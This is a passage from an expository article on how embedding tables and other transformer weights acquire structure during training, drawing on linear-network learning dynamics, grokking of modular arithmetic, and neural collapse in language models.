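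The smallest example is a network with one input weight $a$ and one output weight $b$, whose output for the input 1 is $ab$. Its kernel is $a^2+b^2$. Suppose the target is 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, show that gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so we can work out where training ends.

If both weights start at 0.001, both grow to 1, and the kernel rises from 0.000002 to 2. If $a$ starts at 10 and $b$ at 0, training ends with $a=10.0005$ and $b\approx0.1$, and the kernel only rises from 100 to 100.02. Both networks give the right answer, but only the first changed its input weight noticeably.

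The layers' relative initial sizes also affect how much each one changes. If the input weight $a$ starts at 0 and the output weight $b$ at 10, $a$ moves to 0.1 while $b$ barely changes. An embedding table that starts small and is paired with a large output table could therefore acquire a lot of structure even though the kernel is almost constant.

For the direct path, where a token's score is the dot product $u_\nu\cdot w_\alpha$, the kernel between "ran" after "cat" and "ran" after "dog" is $w_{\text{cat}}\cdot w_{\text{dog}}$. With random embeddings of 1,024 numbers, the size of this product is typically about 3 percent of a vector's squared length, and its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. So learning that "ran" follows "cat" teaches the model almost nothing about whether it follows "dog". If the embeddings stayed fixed, this would remain true throughout training, and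 they would only be arbitrary labels for the tokens.

Trained language models have left that state. The input vectors that Lopardo and colleagues measured ended up far from their random starting values.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

Saxe and colleagues worked out how features develop in a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. With two matrices, the output is $W^{32}W^{21}x$. If $x$ is a one-hot vector, $W^{21}$ is an embedding table and $W^{32}$ is an output table, so the network is the two-table language model from earlier, with a squared error instead of the softmax loss.

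They apply a singular value decomposition to the matrix that records which outputs accompany which inputs. Each resulting pattern, or mode, has a strength $s$. If the network has learned an amount $u$ of a mode, then for suitable starting weights

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad t_{\text{half}}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting amount, $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate and $t_{\text{half}}$ is the time it takes to learn half the mode. At first $u$ is tiny and grows slowly, then it rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Stronger modes rise sooner.

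In this example, the words "cat", "dog", "rose" and "oak" are equally common. "Was" can follow all of them, "ran" can follow the animals, "grew" can follow the plants, and each word can also be followed by one word unique to it. With $u_0=0.001$, the modes develop as follows.

| Mode | Strength | Time to learn half, in units of τ |
|---|---|---|
| What all four words share | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 |
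| Cat against dog, and rose against oak | 1.00 | 3.5 |

The embeddings change accordingly. At time 1.8, "cat" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "dog" and 0.68 with "rose". These values fall to 0.82 and 0.23 at time 2.8, and to 0.37 and 0.14 by the end of training. The gap between the two values shows how clearly the embeddings separate animals from plants. It is widest partway through training and narrows once the network learns what is particular to each word.

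The simplified word2vec of Karkada and colleagues learns its co-occurrence eigenvectors according to the same kind of equation. Once trained, Saxe and colleagues' network keeps only the strongest modes if it has fewer hidden dimensions than there are modes, just as a word embedding keeps only the leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Saxe's group, in which a linear model trained on artificial data from a ring of positions arranged its hidden representations in a circle.

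Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 inputs whose properties came from a branching tree. A linear network with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves well, and a nonlinear network behaved similarly. They warn that the nonlinear network's agreement with the formula probably depends on the problem.

Word frequency complicates the parallel. The formula assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and equally common, but some tokens in a language model's training text are many thousands of times as common as others. If the words in the example were ten times rarer but had the same successors, every term in the equation would be ten times smaller and the same modes would take ten times as long to learn. So the order in which a real embedding table learns distinctions depends on both how common the words are and how sharply their contexts differ.

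### When low frequencies come first

Networks often fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias. The months show how it can arise in an embedding table. Karkada and colleagues derive the size of the wave with $n$ cycles for words on a ring whose co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance:

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how far the co-occurrence reaches. Waves with more cycles are weaker, so they should develop later in training, with the plain circle appearing before its ripples. With the eigenvalues from the earlier months example and a starting squared size of 0.000001, the waves with one, two and three cycles would take about 7, 14 and 22 units of time to develop.

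This order comes from the data and isn't a fixed property of embedding tables. In modular addition with a fixed partner $b$, the task maps each number $a$ to $a+b$, which shifts every wave along the ring without changing its strength. All frequencies are equally strong, so nothing in the statistics favors slow waves. That fits Yao and colleagues' finding that different random starts led to different arrangements.

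### Circles that do arithmetic

The rings in modular addition also have a purpose that the ring of months may lack. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones.

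For a modulus $p$ and a frequency $k$, let $\omega=2\pi k/p$. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, which place the number on a circle. The later layers combine the coordinates of the two inputs:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b .$$

The score of each possible answer $c$ is then $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right remainder.

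On an ordinary clock, $p=12$ and $k=1$. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87) for the sum, which is the position at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With a larger modulus, one circle separates the answers poorly. If $p=113$, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores only 0.0015 less than the right one. Because 113 is prime, this gap is the same for every frequency, but the highest-scoring wrong answers differ, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to eight frequencies, while a network with one feed-forward layer used about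 half as many frequencies as there are numbers. The layers that use the embedding table therefore influence what it contains after training.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing individual frequencies from the network. They found that the circles grew gradually, in a phase between memorisation and the final removal of the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the components responsible for generalising appear before the error on new examples drops sharply.

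Co-occurrence can't explain these circles, because if every pair of inputs is equally common, 9 appears with 5 as often as with any other number. The embeddings instead reflect how a number and its partner jointly determine the answer, which belongs to the order-1 label signature. Co-occurrence is enough to produce the circle of months, though the model might then use that circle. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gromov and related work for the suggestion that circular representations help language models answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

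Multiplication shows even more clearly that the task shapes the arrangement. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of putting the numbers in their usual order. When the modulus is prime, all the nonzero numbers are powers of a single number, called a generator, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents. With modulus 7 and generator 3, the powers in order are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If the numbers are placed around a ring in that order, multiplication is again a rotation, and the paper finds that a few frequencies are then enough to describe the embedding.

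If so, embeddings trained for one task should help only with tasks that need the same ring. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tested such transfers. Embeddings trained on addition sped up learning on subtraction, and vice versa. Embeddings trained on multiplication didn't help with either operation, and embeddings trained on addition or subtraction didn't help with multiplication.

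None of this requires an embedding table. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating model on modular addition with pictures of numbers. That model also encoded its inputs as periodic features and combined them with trigonometric identities. In the version the paper analysed, each number had one fixed picture, so the layers had to build the periodic features from fixed vectors, much like those in a frozen embedding table. This is the best evidence here that training can produce the same feature in a table or in the layers above it.

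### Does meaning survive when only the label counts?

Research on image classifiers gives a reason to expect that training won't organise representations by similarity. Neural collapse sets in when training continues long after a classifier gets every training example right. All images of one class end up with the same last-layer vector, and all classes end up equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs. With $K$ equally common classes, the cosine between any two class vectors is $-1/(K-1)$.

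Language models seem to face the same risk, because most long contexts occur only once and so have a single correct next token. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) built three artificial languages to test whether related contexts still get similar vectors.

In the simplest task, each of 800 examples consists of a unique ID, a shade such as dark red and a shape such as small circle. The transformer has to name the broad combination, here red circle, out of eight. The labels are separate classes, so red circle is no closer to red square than to blue star. The researchers compared the last-layer vectors of all the examples to see whether their similarity depended on the number of shared attributes or only on the label.

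Early in training, around epoch 30 in the largest model, similarities between vectors followed the shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. Over 10,000 epochs this pattern faded, and the vectors moved towards the arrangement that neural collapse predicts. Larger models showed both phases more strongly, so a lack of space didn't cause the early pattern. The early pattern also appeared when the researchers compared only examples with different labels.

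The other two languages, one with simple sentence templates and one with nested phrases, gave a similar result, but the collapse was less complete. In the language with nested phrases, narrow models kept much of the early organisation to the end of training.

### Shared rows as the cause

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the two phases in a model that is little more than an embedding table. It adds up the input embeddings of an example, rescales the sum to length 1 and compares it with one fixed output vector per label. They prove that, if the model starts without strong preferences, the first training step changes the vectors of the examples approximately in proportion to

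$$W\,(I+m\,B^{\top}B),$$

where $m$ is the number of examples per label, $W$ contains the output vectors and $B$ lists the attributes of each label. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the unique IDs. The term $B^{\top}B$ counts shared attributes, and it appears because every red example uses the same row for "red".

The experiment has eight labels with 100 examples of each. If each attribute is one token, the formula gives a cosine of 0.43 between the first changes for red circle and red square, −0.14 for red circle and blue circle, and −0.71 for red circle and blue square. Sharing a colour raises the cosine more than sharing a shape because each of the two colours occurs in twice as many examples as each of the four shapes. After a full collapse, all three cosines would be −0.14.

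The model can reach that state because each example has its own ID, and training can use the ID's embedding to cancel whatever the colour and shape contribute. Zhao and colleagues prove that the best possible solution is fully collapsed, but they assume that training finds it. Without the rescaling, the vectors keep their semantic organisation to the end of training.

This doesn't imply that an embedding table should lose its structure, because the vectors that collapse represent whole contexts. Even when a context has one correct answer, its tokens each occur with many answers. "Dark red" and the other shades of red all appear with the same four labels, and only the IDs have a single label each. Similarly, in ordinary text, many different tokens follow "cat", even if no long passage containing it ever recurs.

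Language models are also unlikely to reach the second phase. These transformers saw the same examples 10,000 times, but a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results apply to training on fresh text, and they note that short contexts at the start of a document do recur with different next tokens.

### The same statistics in other weights

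Embedding learning does not seem to be a special case, because corpus statistics also enter other weights in the network. In Im and colleagues' theory, the attention and output matrices of a model without a learned embedding table contain bigram, interchangeability and context statistics. The theory also predicts that all layers start out learning the same combination of these statistics.

Im and colleagues also measured how much their three-layer model relies on these statistics. They removed the predicted part from one weight matrix at a time, starting from a trained loss of 5.35. Removing the bigram part of the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Removing the predicted part of the matrix that transforms copied content, in any one layer, raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. For the matrices that determine where attention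 goes, the loss never rose above 5.36. The theory predicts this small effect because these matrices learn most slowly.

Layers soon start to differ from one another. Im and colleagues examined the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia-1.4B, and found that the heads in layer 13 diverged from one another soonest.

The theory leaves out feed-forward layers. For those, Im and colleagues have only the earlier result on Pythia's first layer. Their small model's residual stream also has one entry per vocabulary word, so every weight matrix has a row for each word and resembles an embedding table more than an ordinary transformer's matrices do.

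### What a lookup table can't inherit

In an ordinary transformer, the difference between the table and the layers comes from their inputs. Suppose a weight matrix receives the vector $x$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by $-\eta\,\delta x^{\top}$. For another input $x'$, the matrix's output then changes by

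$$-\eta\,\delta\,(x\cdot x').$$

A layer therefore applies what it learns from one input to every input with a similar vector. In the earlier toy example, the vectors for "bank" after "river" and after "savings" had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.6, so a training step on one changes the layer's output for the other 60 percent as much.

One-hot vectors of different tokens have a dot product of 0, so a gradient step on "cat" changes only the embedding row for "cat", however similar other words are. The rows for "cat" and "dog" can become similar only if they receive similar gradients $\delta$, which happens when similar changes to both rows would reduce the loss. In later layers, similarity can also come from the input vectors, because an update on one input also changes the layer's output for similar inputs.

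This makes the table slow to learn about rare tokens. In a run of 36 billion tokens, a token that makes up a millionth of the text occurs 36,000 times. Its input row receives gradients only from those occurrences, while the layers' weights receive them from all 36 billion positions. A tied table is an exception because it also serves as the output layer.

Another difference is that the embedding table gives a token the same vector in every context. Attention and feed-forward weights are also fixed after training and also reflect averages over the corpus, but they act on a vector that already contains information from the current text, so their output can differ between two uses of "bank". An embedding can only support those differences, for example by including both a financial and a river component for later layers to select from.

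The same limit applies to modular addition. The embedding table can represent 9 and 5 as points on a circle, but it looks up each number separately, so the later layers have to add them. With a modulus of 113, the table could store the sums only if each of the 12,769 ordered pairs had its own token.
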